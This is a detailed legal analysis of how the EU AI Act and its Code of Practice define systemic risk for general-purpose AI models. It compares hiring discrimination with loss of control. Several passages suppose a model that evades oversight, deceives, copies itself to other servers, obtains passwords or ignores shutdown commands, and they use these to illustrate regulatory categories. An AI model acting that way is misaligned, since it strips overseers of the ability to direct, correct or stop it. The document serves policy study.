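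The presidency's draft of 28 November used 10^26. By 7 December the figure was 10^25, according to a compromise document seen by the news site Euractiv and described in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). According to the Council's January note, 10^25 was higher than Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the Council's own figure. The note does not give Parliament's number, so there is no basis for assuming Parliament asked for 10^21.

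The idea came from research on AI governance. Kutterer credits the "Center for AI Governance", probably the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper she cites for this is about the growth of training compute rather than legal thresholds. A July 2023 paper on frontier models (the most capable ones) is stronger evidence. It suggested that any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 operations could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

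The Council's mandate included the same number a few months later. The October note said the idea came from researchers but did not name them, so the link to this paper remains an inference. The inference is fairly strong because the presidency also used compute to identify models whose abilities nobody yet fully understood.

The stricter tier therefore combines duties modelled on platform law with an entry test from the literature on dangerous capabilities. Kutterer doubts that the two match, because "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" may not mean the same thing as the Act's "high-impact capabilities". Most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, including bias and harm to privacy, had also appeared in smaller models. A threshold designed to identify new dangers may therefore miss existing risks that have become widespread.

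She also expects any fixed number to become less useful as smaller models, trained on more and better data, outperform larger ones. Lawmakers anticipated this, so the January text requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and allows it to place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier by individual decision.

### The sources of Recital 110

Recital 110 of the final Act gives examples of systemic risk from general-purpose AI models. An earlier version, numbered 60m, appears in the compromise text of January 2024. Its opening sentence resembles wording in the Digital Services Act. A longer passage then describes what "international approaches" have identified, without naming any.

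Two international texts from the weeks before the deal are close matches. The G7, whose meetings the EU attends, published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain.

| Passage in recital 60m | Closest earlier text | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
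| Foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes and public security | Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Similar wording; the November draft used a very similar phrase to explain that Act |
| Spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content | Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Partial; Article 34 names only illegal content |
| Major accidents; disruption of critical sectors | No equivalent in Article 34 | None found |
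| Intentional misuse; unintended problems of control | Bletchley Declaration | Nearly identical wording |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; self-replication | G7 code | Nearly identical wording |
| Harmful bias and discrimination; disinformation; harm to privacy | G7 code | Nearly identical wording |
| A chain reaction that affects a whole city or community | G7 code | Nearly identical wording |

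The wording in the last four rows is so close that independent drafting is very unlikely. The recital states that it draws on international work, so the general borrowing is documented even though it gives no titles. The evidence for a link to the Digital Services Act is weaker for this recital, because EU laws often reuse standard phrases. The best evidence is in the draft of 28 November, where a recital on that Act already referred to "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes".

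International negotiators had listed discrimination and threats to privacy next to weapons and self-replicating models in the G7 code before EU lawmakers finished their own list in Recital 110. The wording therefore does not support a neat split in which the recital's rights came from platform law and its catastrophes from AI safety.

The risk of a chain reaction is also the item most like systemic risk in banking. It seems to have entered the Act from the G7 code, and there is no sign that it came from EU financial law.

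The whole list entered the Act late, in the nine days between the draft of 28 November and the December compromise. The November draft had recitals on the Digital Services Act and a placeholder for more on how the two laws relate, but no general list of systemic risks. Kutterer's summary of the compromise includes discriminatory content, weapons development, cyber warfare and self-replicating models. She suggests that time pressure, the debate about existential risk and the example of the Digital Services Act probably all influenced the result. Her explanation fits the dates, since negotiators were still trying to end the deadlock over foundation models during those nine days.

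## What the AI Act's definition covers, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the final Act, in the European Commission's copy, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, which can come from "their reach" or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition does not mention catastrophe, mass death or irreversible harm.

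Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose AI models. The name is a little misleading, because the test compares a model with other models and does not measure its impact on people.

### Which models enter the tier, and which risks providers must assess

Article 51 places models in the stricter tier mainly on the basis of what they can do. Article 55 then sets out what the providers of those models must look for, based on the harm a model could cause.

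The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, gives two routes into the systemic-risk tier. A model enters if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities "or an impact" under the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Palumbo, points (a) to (e) of that annex concern capabilities, including computing power, while (f) and (g) concern reach. A model with ordinary abilities and a huge customer base could therefore enter the tier, but only if the Commission designated it.

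For the most advanced models, the law uses training compute as a shortcut. Engineers estimate compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is:

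6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost four times the threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The calculation does not include how many people use the model or what effects it has, such as discrimination.

A company can make this calculation in advance, and under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it should do so before the main training run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception, for instance because its benchmark results are well below those of the most advanced models. The company must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

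In its guidelines, the Commission rejects the argument that safeguards have already dealt with a model's systemic risk. A company that has trained its model to refuse every question about pathogens still has a model with systemic risk, because it must keep assessing and mitigating that risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

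artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the duties that follow. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. It must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Article 55 has no list of risks, so the scope of this duty depends on Article 3(65).

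The hiring case has to pass both tests. If the thousand vendors build on a model below the threshold and the Commission does not designate it, the developer has no duty under Article 55 to look for discrimination, however broadly anyone reads the definition.

### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

This phrase favours the catastrophic concern more than any other part of the definition, although how much depends on what "specific" means.

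On a narrow reading, a risk counts as systemic only if it arises from abilities that the most advanced models have and other models lack. Hiring bias would then not qualify, since much simpler software can mark down applicants with foreign names. Loss of control would fit better, because a model needs considerable skill to obtain passwords, copy itself and resist shutdown.

On a broad reading, these capabilities need only contribute substantially to the risk. Vendors may have picked the model because it is unusually good at reading CVs, and employers may trust its scores for the same reason. The model's capabilities would then help explain why one flaw affects so many applicants, even if a weaker model could have the same flaw.

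The ordinary meaning of "specific" supports the narrow reading, as does the opening of a sentence in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, under which systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The European Commission's guidelines similarly let a provider show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. But this makes high capabilities a precondition for systemic risk, which is a weaker claim than the narrow reading. A frontier model could meet the precondition and still discriminate in ways that smaller models also do.

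The same sentence of Recital 111 also counts against the narrow reading, because it treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission used Annex XIII to designate a model with ordinary abilities because of its reach, the provider would have to assess the model's systemic risks, but on the narrow reading there would be none, since none would come from frontier capabilities. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that result. The definition contains no exception for designated models, though a defender of the narrow reading could argue that they are a special case.

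The Commission's documents differ in emphasis. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. It lists "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" alongside weapons development and problems of control as examples of such risks. The 2025 guidelines put more weight on capability, at least when a provider contests its model's classification as posing systemic risk.

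The narrow reading would still include some risks to fundamental rights. A highly capable model might identify an anonymous whistleblower by comparing her writing style with millions of public posts. If weaker models could not do this, the threat to her privacy would be specific to high-impact capabilities. The narrow reading excludes any harm that weaker models can also cause, whichever right or interest it affects.

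For that reason, the narrow reading could also exclude catastrophic risks. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as models improve. If only three models could guide an untrained person through making a toxin this year, but fifty cheap ones could do it two years later, the danger would have grown. Yet on a strict version of the narrow reading it would no longer be systemic, because the ability would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. People worried about mass-casualty weapons therefore also have reason to be careful with this reading.

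### "Significant impact on the Union market" and "reach"

The market wording fits both concerns rather awkwardly. Palumbo connects it to the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to remove obstacles to its internal market. In his view, there may be no real difference between harm to the market and wider social harm that affects the market indirectly. A deadly epidemic would clearly qualify, since it would close businesses and disrupt trade. Discrimination is harder to fit, because a rejected applicant is wronged even if employers fill every job and the labour market carries on as before. The definition also gives no figure for a "significant" impact.

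It is also unclear whether the model or the risk must have this impact. "Their reach" is plural, so it cannot grammatically refer to "a risk" and most likely refers to the models. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it mentions a model's impact due to "its reach". If the model must have the impact, a provider with a very large customer base meets the condition for all of its risks at once. If each risk needs its own market impact, the provider could argue that biased CV scores alone do not disturb the market enough. Palumbo's paraphrase attaches the impact to the risks, so the grammatical point is far from settled.

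The reach criterion fits harms to fundamental rights better than loss of control, because a biased model does more damage as more firms build on it. A model could begin to escape human control in one laboratory, before it has any customers. The definition does not exclude loss of control, though, because its final wording allows harmful effects as an alternative to reach.

The phrase "at Union level" in Article 55 also leaves unclear whether harm concentrated in one country counts. For example, a model might mark down applicants only when their CVs are in Estonian. The provider could ignore this harm if the phrase requires harm across the EU, but not if it only tells providers to consider the EU as a whole. The second interpretation seems more plausible, because Recital 110 includes a chain reaction that affects no more than "an entire city".

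### Foreseeable effects and the protected interests

The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The word "actual" covers harms such as discrimination, which auditors can measure. A regulator can also act on a disaster that has never happened, such as loss of control, which would hardly fit the definition without the words "reasonably foreseeable".

The definition does not specify how strong the forecast must be. If a model tried to copy itself in three of 100 contained tests, one expert might call an escape foreseeable, while another might attribute the attempts to the artificial set-up. A provider and the AI Office could disagree in the same way.

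The list of protected interests includes fundamental rights by name, so an interpretation that excluded them completely would contradict the article. Loss of control fits under safety, public security and society as a whole, and also under fundamental rights if people die. Palumbo notes that the list looks closed, unlike the open one in the Digital Services Act, but that "society as a whole" is vague enough to make it open in practice. The definition does not rank these interests, so it does not put a threat to life ahead of a threat to privacy.

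Recital 110 shows that lawmakers had both concerns in mind. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as well as "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". It also lists a model's fairness, autonomy and access to tools among the conditions that influence systemic risk. The inclusion of fairness suggests that discrimination can be a systemic risk.

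A recital cannot add a risk that the article excludes, but it can help a court choose between two meanings of "specific to". Recital 110 is therefore good evidence for the broad reading, though a court could still read it as covering only discrimination that needs frontier capabilities.

### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

The value chain is the series of companies a model passes through on its way to users. This phrase fits the hiring case better than any other in the definition, because the model and its bias pass from the developer to the software vendors and then to employers.

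The value chain condition appears to cover an escaped model that copies itself from server to server, although a strict reader could object that the harm never enters the value chain because no customer helps the model spread. The condition requires only that a risk or its effects *can* spread through the value chain, and a model with a tendency to resist control would carry that tendency into every product that contains the model. Recital 110 also lists models that make copies of themselves, which would make little sense if the condition excluded them.

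It is harder to say whether the Act covers harm that starts inside the developer's own company. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the European Commission counts everything from the start of the main training run as part of the model's life. A company that plans to sell a model must therefore consider the risk that it escapes before release. But the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. If a company used its most capable model only for its own research, it could argue that Article 55 does not apply. A company could lose control of a model that has no customers, so this is a serious gap for anyone who wants the Act to prevent loss of control.

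### The two cases under both readings

The table applies the definition to a model that is already in the tier. An answer without a label holds under both readings.

| Phrase in Article 3(65) | Hiring discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Narrow: no, because simpler models can have the same bias. Broad: yes, if the model's abilities help explain its wide use | Narrow: yes, if escape takes skills that other models lack. Broad: yes |
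| "Significant impact on the Union market" | Probably, if the bias distorts recruitment across many firms | Yes, if the escape causes large-scale harm |
| "Reach" | Yes, through a thousand vendors | Possibly not, but harmful effects are enough |
| "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Actual, once auditors have measured them | Foreseeable, if the test evidence is convincing |
| Protected interests | Fundamental rights | Safety, public security, society as a whole and the right to life |
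| "Propagated at scale across the value chain" | Yes, from developer to vendor to employer | Probably, if the developer sells the model; doubtful for a purely internal one |
| Result | Narrow: outside. Broad: inside | Narrow: probably inside. Broad: inside |

Hiring discrimination meets nearly every condition more easily than loss of control does, but the narrow reading of the word "specific" excludes it from the category. That is why participants in the drafting of the Code of Practice later argued over it. Loss of control fits the category more securely under either reading, but its inclusion depends more on forecasts and on whether the model reaches the market.

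### Models inside very large platforms

A model may also be part of a service that already has to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The November 2023 draft proposed a presumption for this situation, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118* contains the final version. If a social network with 100 million EU users adds a chatbot that runs on a model with systemic risk, and covers it in its yearly DSA assessment, regulators should presume that the network has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The exception is for "significant systemic risks" identified in the model that the DSA does not cover.

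This could separate the two concerns in practice. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act names fundamental rights, so a platform that had assessed how its chatbot affects privacy and discrimination would have a good claim to the presumption. Help with biological weapons or a model's escape during training looks more like a risk that platform law does not cover. The division is unclear, though, because Article 34 also includes public security and "any systemic risks" from the service. A platform could argue that it had already considered the weapons risk, but its assessment concerns the service and may reveal little about what the underlying model could do elsewhere.

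Recital 118 does not specify who must identify risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. If nobody runs the tests that would reveal a dangerous capability, the presumption may stand. The presumption is also legally weak because it appears in a recital. Article 55 lets providers demonstrate compliance through a code of practice, a harmonised standard or other adequate means, and does not mention assessments under the Digital Services Act.

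Recital 32 of the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers AI systems that are very large platforms or part of one. It describes the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act as the "first point of entry" for these systems. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards and act on breaches of the AI Act. The officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask the Office for its opinion, but either side may use information gathered under the other law only if the company agrees. A company could therefore limit the AI Office's use of evidence from its platform assessment.

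ChatGPT is likely to test these arrangements. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and it must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 119* shows that lawmakers anticipated chatbots that search the web and add the results to their existing knowledge. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between Search and Platform* for classifying ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, because it also stores what users type and the custom versions they build.

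ChatGPT's new duties include assessing risks to fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports. OpenAI could invoke Recital 118 for these risks when they arise inside ChatGPT. But the recital would be of little use to the model's developer in the hiring case, because a recruitment firm's own product built on an OpenAI model is outside the designated service.

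### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

The tier can also miss models that might contribute to mass harm. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the missing parts. This can speed up work on vaccines, but it might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

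The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. Modest help at several steps can greatly increase the overall chance of success. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, the overall chance would be about 0.8%. Raising four of those chances to 60% would double it to about 1.6%.

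Those percentages are only an illustration. The researchers' ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, not laboratory tests. The researchers also cite other scientists who doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk. The case is better evidence of a gap in the law than of danger from ESM3.

The gap exists because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. Yet Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider before designating a model as having systemic risk. Lawmakers apparently expected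 some biological models to fall into that category, but a model that handles only proteins may never be assessed under Annex XIII because it may not count as general-purpose.

Under the guidelines, however, a model that fails the usual test still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 predicts structures, designs new proteins and labels their functions. Whether that range is wide enough depends on whether tasks within one science can count as general. The Commission's examples suggest not, since they exclude specialised models of weather or physical systems even when trained with 10^24 operations.

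The reported compute figures are also inconsistent. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which would put it above the Commission's threshold of 10^23. But they also report 771 billion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 6.5 × 10^21. The larger figure may belong to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the small downloadable model fails the Commission's compute test as well as its language test, and dropping the language requirement alone would not change its status. Both figures are below 10^25, so ESM3 could enter the stricter tier only if the Commission designated it.

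The researchers want the Commission to do that and to revise its guidelines. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that a model could enter the tier under Annex XIII without being general-purpose. This would be more robust but slower. Lawmakers would also have to change Article 3(65), because it defines systemic risks as coming only from general-purpose AI models.

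## How the risk list changed across four versions of the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act does not list systemic risks, but under Recital 116 the Code of Practice should help to establish a taxonomy of them. The independent experts whom the Commission had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs therefore had to decide what the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) means in practice. They wrote three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign must assess every risk it makes mandatory.

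### From six mandatory risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six mandatory risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as major accidents or large-scale invasions of privacy.

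The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December (European Commission, 2025). It listed five mandatory risks, because the chairs had merged automated research into loss of control. It also had a separate list of additional risks, whose status was unclear because one section committed signatories to considering them, while another only invited signatories to draw on the list.

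In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the chairs cut discrimination from the mandatory risks, leaving four. They moved it to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", which also held the other risks to rights. Despite that wording, signatories had to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The chairs made this less clear in a note to the same draft, which described additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate".

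The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) kept the four mandatory risks and called them "specified systemic risks". It also required signatories to search for others, including risks to fundamental rights. This change followed objections such as *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a position paper from the digital-rights organisation CDT.

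The table uses these labels:

- **Mandatory:** every signatory must assess the risk.
- **Optional:** signatories may add it.
- **Additional:** it is on the second draft's separate list.
- **Conditional:** signatories must add it if it is foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities.
- **Process:** signatories must draw on it when they compile possible risks, and then decide whether it is systemic.
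- **Absent:** the text does not name it as a risk, although a broader entry may cover it.

| Risk | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | Mar 2025 | Jul 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
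| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Mandatory, within loss of oversight | Mandatory, within loss of control | Mandatory, within loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Conditional | Process |
| Privacy | Optional | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Surveillance | Optional | Additional | Absent | Absent |
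| Freedom of expression | Absent | Absent | Conditional | Process |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Other illegal, hateful or false content | Mandatory for disinformation, within manipulation | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Harm to democratic processes | Optional | Additional | Conditional | Process |
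| Major accidents | Optional | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Harm to critical infrastructure | Optional | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Environmental harm | Optional | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Harm to animals and other non-humans | Absent | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Economic or financial instability | Optional | Additional | Conditional | Process |
| Loss of human agency | Optional | Additional | Absent | Absent |
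| Dependence on a small number of models | Absent | Additional | Absent | Absent |
| Malfunction, or a model's control of physical systems | Absent | Additional | Absent | Absent |
| Harm to public mental health | Absent | Absent | Absent | Process |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Process |
| Other harm to public health, safety, public security or rights | Optional | Additional | Conditional | Process |

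Privacy was never a mandatory item on the risk list. Discrimination was the only risk to fundamental rights with its own mandatory entry, so it was the only one to lose that status in March.

The entry on dependence on a small number of models appeared only in the December draft. It concerned "single points of failures" and is the entry closest to systemic risk in banking. It also fits the hiring case. The chairs gave no specific reason for dropping it.

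### Why discrimination left the mandatory list

The first draft had a single line on "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The line resembles Recital 110 of the AI Act, but the recital refers to harmful discrimination, whether or not it is illegal.

In December the chairs added two examples: the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. The second is almost exactly the hiring case. The chairs excluded intentional misuse, so an employer telling a model to reject foreign applicants would not have counted.

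In the European Commission's March draft, the chairs gave two reasons for the cut. They wanted to focus the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some serious risks. They named the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the previous draft. In December, the chairs kept discrimination on the list even though specificity to high-impact capabilities was already one of their criteria. The legal definition had not changed since, so they must have read that criterion more strictly or given it more weight.

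The December wording may explain why discrimination was cut. The chairs described discrimination as coming from a model's "propensities" (its tendencies), whereas Article 3(65) refers to capabilities, and a model can be biased without being highly capable. But the same draft also listed misalignment with human intent as a propensity, and loss of control remained mandatory. A defender of the cut could reply that a misaligned model is dangerous only if it is also capable, which is much less true of a biased model.

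The argument that other laws already cover these risks is stronger for some risks than for others. The Digital Services Act covers hateful posts on a large social network, but in the hiring case, the high-risk rules apply to each vendor's tool and not to the shared model.

The chairs also changed the traits they associated with systemic risk. In November they included gradual as well as sudden harm, and "low-impact high-probability" risks as well as rare disasters. From December they emphasised harm that happens fast, sets off chain reactions, is hard to reverse, or can be great even when only a few people cause it. These traits fit a pandemic or an escaped model better than biased CV scores. The December draft also had practical criteria that favoured including discrimination on the list, such as whether providers could assess a risk and whether anyone had already done so. The chairs removed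 these criteria in March because they might change and could depend on each company's situation.

### Loss of control and the other specified risks

In November the entry on loss of control covered the "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The chairs renamed it "loss of human oversight" in December and added deception and evasion of oversight. They restored the old name in March after participants said it was clearer.

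The December and March entries tied loss of control to a harmful result, such as a threat to public safety, but the final July entry does not. Suppose a model ignores a shutdown command in a contained test and nobody is hurt. A provider could have argued under the March wording that this did not indicate a large-scale threat. The July wording makes the test result plainly relevant, although the provider must still estimate how likely and severe any harm would be.

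Merging automated research into loss of control narrowed the list in one respect. The November draft treated faster AI development as a risk of its own because it could lead to unpredictable new models. The final text treats models that autonomously create or improve other models as a possible cause of loss of control. If a company's researchers used a model to work twice as fast but still directed every experiment, the company could argue that no loss of control had occurred. The final text still lists the ability to automate research as a source of risk.

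Samwald and colleagues define the four specified risks as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or obtain a weapon, or by making the weapon more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for weaknesses in software.
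- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Manipulation is the only one of the four risks whose definition mentions fundamental rights. The definition includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. Hiring bias would not normally fit, because giving an applicant a low score is not an attempt to change what anyone believes or does.

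### How signatories look for other systemic risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the final text, signatories must always include the four specified risks. They must also look for others in three steps:

1. They compile a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. They start from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also take into account incidents, near misses, what they know about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.
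2. They analyse each risk's characteristics, such as its nature under Appendix 1.2 and its sources under Appendix 1.3.
3. They decide which of these risks are systemic.

Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential characteristics" of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The Act's grammar is ambiguous about whether the model or the risk must have the market impact. The appendix applies this condition to the risk, which makes it harder for discrimination to meet. However, the Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority if it conflicts with the appendix.

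The appendix also lists six "contributing characteristics". Four are the traits the chairs had emphasised since December, and the two new ones are whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities and whether it grows with the model's reach. There is no rule for how many of them a risk must have or how to weigh them.

Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk, including discriminatory bias and the number of businesses that use the model. In July the chairs expanded the list to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A source is something that may give rise to a risk, so finding bias in a model does not by itself make discrimination a systemic risk.

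### From an identified risk to a release decision

Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to write scenarios of how the harm could happen. For loss of control, one scenario might be an escape that begins with a stolen password. The March draft required at least one scenario for each risk, while the final text requires an "appropriate" number.

Commitment 3 then requires the signatory to analyse each identified risk. The signatory gathers outside information, for instance from incident databases or interviews with affected groups. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, maps the paths from cause to harm, and estimates probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The signatory must also keep monitoring the model after release.

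Under Commitment 4, the signatory decides whether each risk is acceptable, usually using risk tiers. A tier is a level of risk defined by what the model can do. For loss of control, a signatory might set one tier at a model that can copy itself to another server when given the password, and a higher tier at a model that can find the password itself. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

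The rules on tiers changed in every version. The November draft would have required signatories to sort dangerous capabilities and tendencies into tiers of severity. The European Commission's December draft required tiers for every identified risk, and in March the chairs limited this duty to the four mandatory risks. The final text again makes tiers the default for every identified risk. Signatories can use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four specified risks, which must have tiers.

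The signatory must add a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that its tests underestimate the model. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, reduce the risk, and repeat the assessment. Safety measures can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. Separate security measures protect the model from theft.

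### The hiring case under the final Code

Suppose the developer of the biased hiring model has signed the Code, and its model is in the systemic-risk tier.

| Step | What happens in the hiring case | How the developer's judgement could end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Compile possible risks | Appendix 1.1 gives non-discrimination as an example, so the developer must draw on it | It decides that bias from its model could not be systemic |
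| Check the essential characteristics | The bias clearly spreads from developer to vendor to employer | It decides that simpler software has the same bias, or that the effect on the market is too small |
| Weigh the contributing characteristics | The harm grows with reach but builds up slowly | It gives the slow pace more weight than the reach |
| Write scenarios and analyse the risk | The developer compares scores for CVs that differ only in the name | It cannot simply stop here, but a narrow test may find no bias |
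| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | The developer applies criteria it has set itself | It finds the measured bias acceptable |
| Mitigate and reassess | The developer retrains the model and tests it again | It finds the remaining bias acceptable |

The first opportunity is weak, since a company would struggle to explain why a risk that the Code names could not be a candidate. The check for essential characteristics matters most, because a developer that adopts the narrow reading of "specific" can stop there, before comparing any CVs, so nobody may ever learn how biased the model is.

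If the risk gets further in the assessment, the outcome depends on the criteria the developer chooses. Tiers would be a poor fit because they must be defined by capabilities, and discrimination is not usually a skill that improves from one model to the next. The developer could instead set a limit on unequal treatment. Suppose it accepts a gap of up to one percentage point between the rejection rates for foreign and local names on otherwise identical CVs, and measures a gap of 0.8 points in testing. If 400,000 applicants with foreign names pass through the vendors' tools each year, 3,200 of them would miss an interview because of the model, and the developer could still call the risk acceptable. A safety margin of 0.3 points would lower the limit to 0.7, and the same model would fail.

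The first three rows of the table don't apply to loss of control because it is a specified risk. A developer must write scenarios, run an analysis and set tiers, no matter how unlikely it thinks an escape is. It can still accept the result too readily, but by then it has produced evidence that the AI Office can examine.

Measure 7.3 also provides some check on the earlier decisions about discrimination, because it requires signatories to describe in their reports to the AI Office how they looked for risks of the types in Appendix 1.1. A company that never considered fundamental rights would have to leave a visible gap or give a false account. But the measure does not expressly require a reason for each risk the company rejected, so a short description of the procedure might be enough.

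### How to read Appendix 1 when it is unclear

Under recital (i) of the chapter, Signatories should resolve doubtful cases by interpreting Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Earlier drafts had similar rules. The final version adds that purposive interpretation (reading a text according to its aim) is particularly important because AI is developing quickly.

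The rule gives mixed guidance on the hiring case. Probability is a reason to include discrimination, since auditors can show that it is already happening. The aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks also counts against a reading that would let a company stop before testing anything. But the definition depends on the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which caused the doubt.

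Appendix 1.2 modestly supports the broad reading. It lists a risk's increasing with model capabilities as a contributing characteristic, meaning that a systemic risk can lack it. On the narrow reading, nearly every systemic risk would have this characteristic, so listing it separately would serve little purpose.

The chairs preferred the narrow reading. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They urged the Commission to announce that it reads the duties as covering only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their immediate worry was that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold, although they had written the chapter for about five to 15 providers. But the proposal would also limit which risks those providers had to assess,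 and hiring bias would probably be among the first risks excluded.

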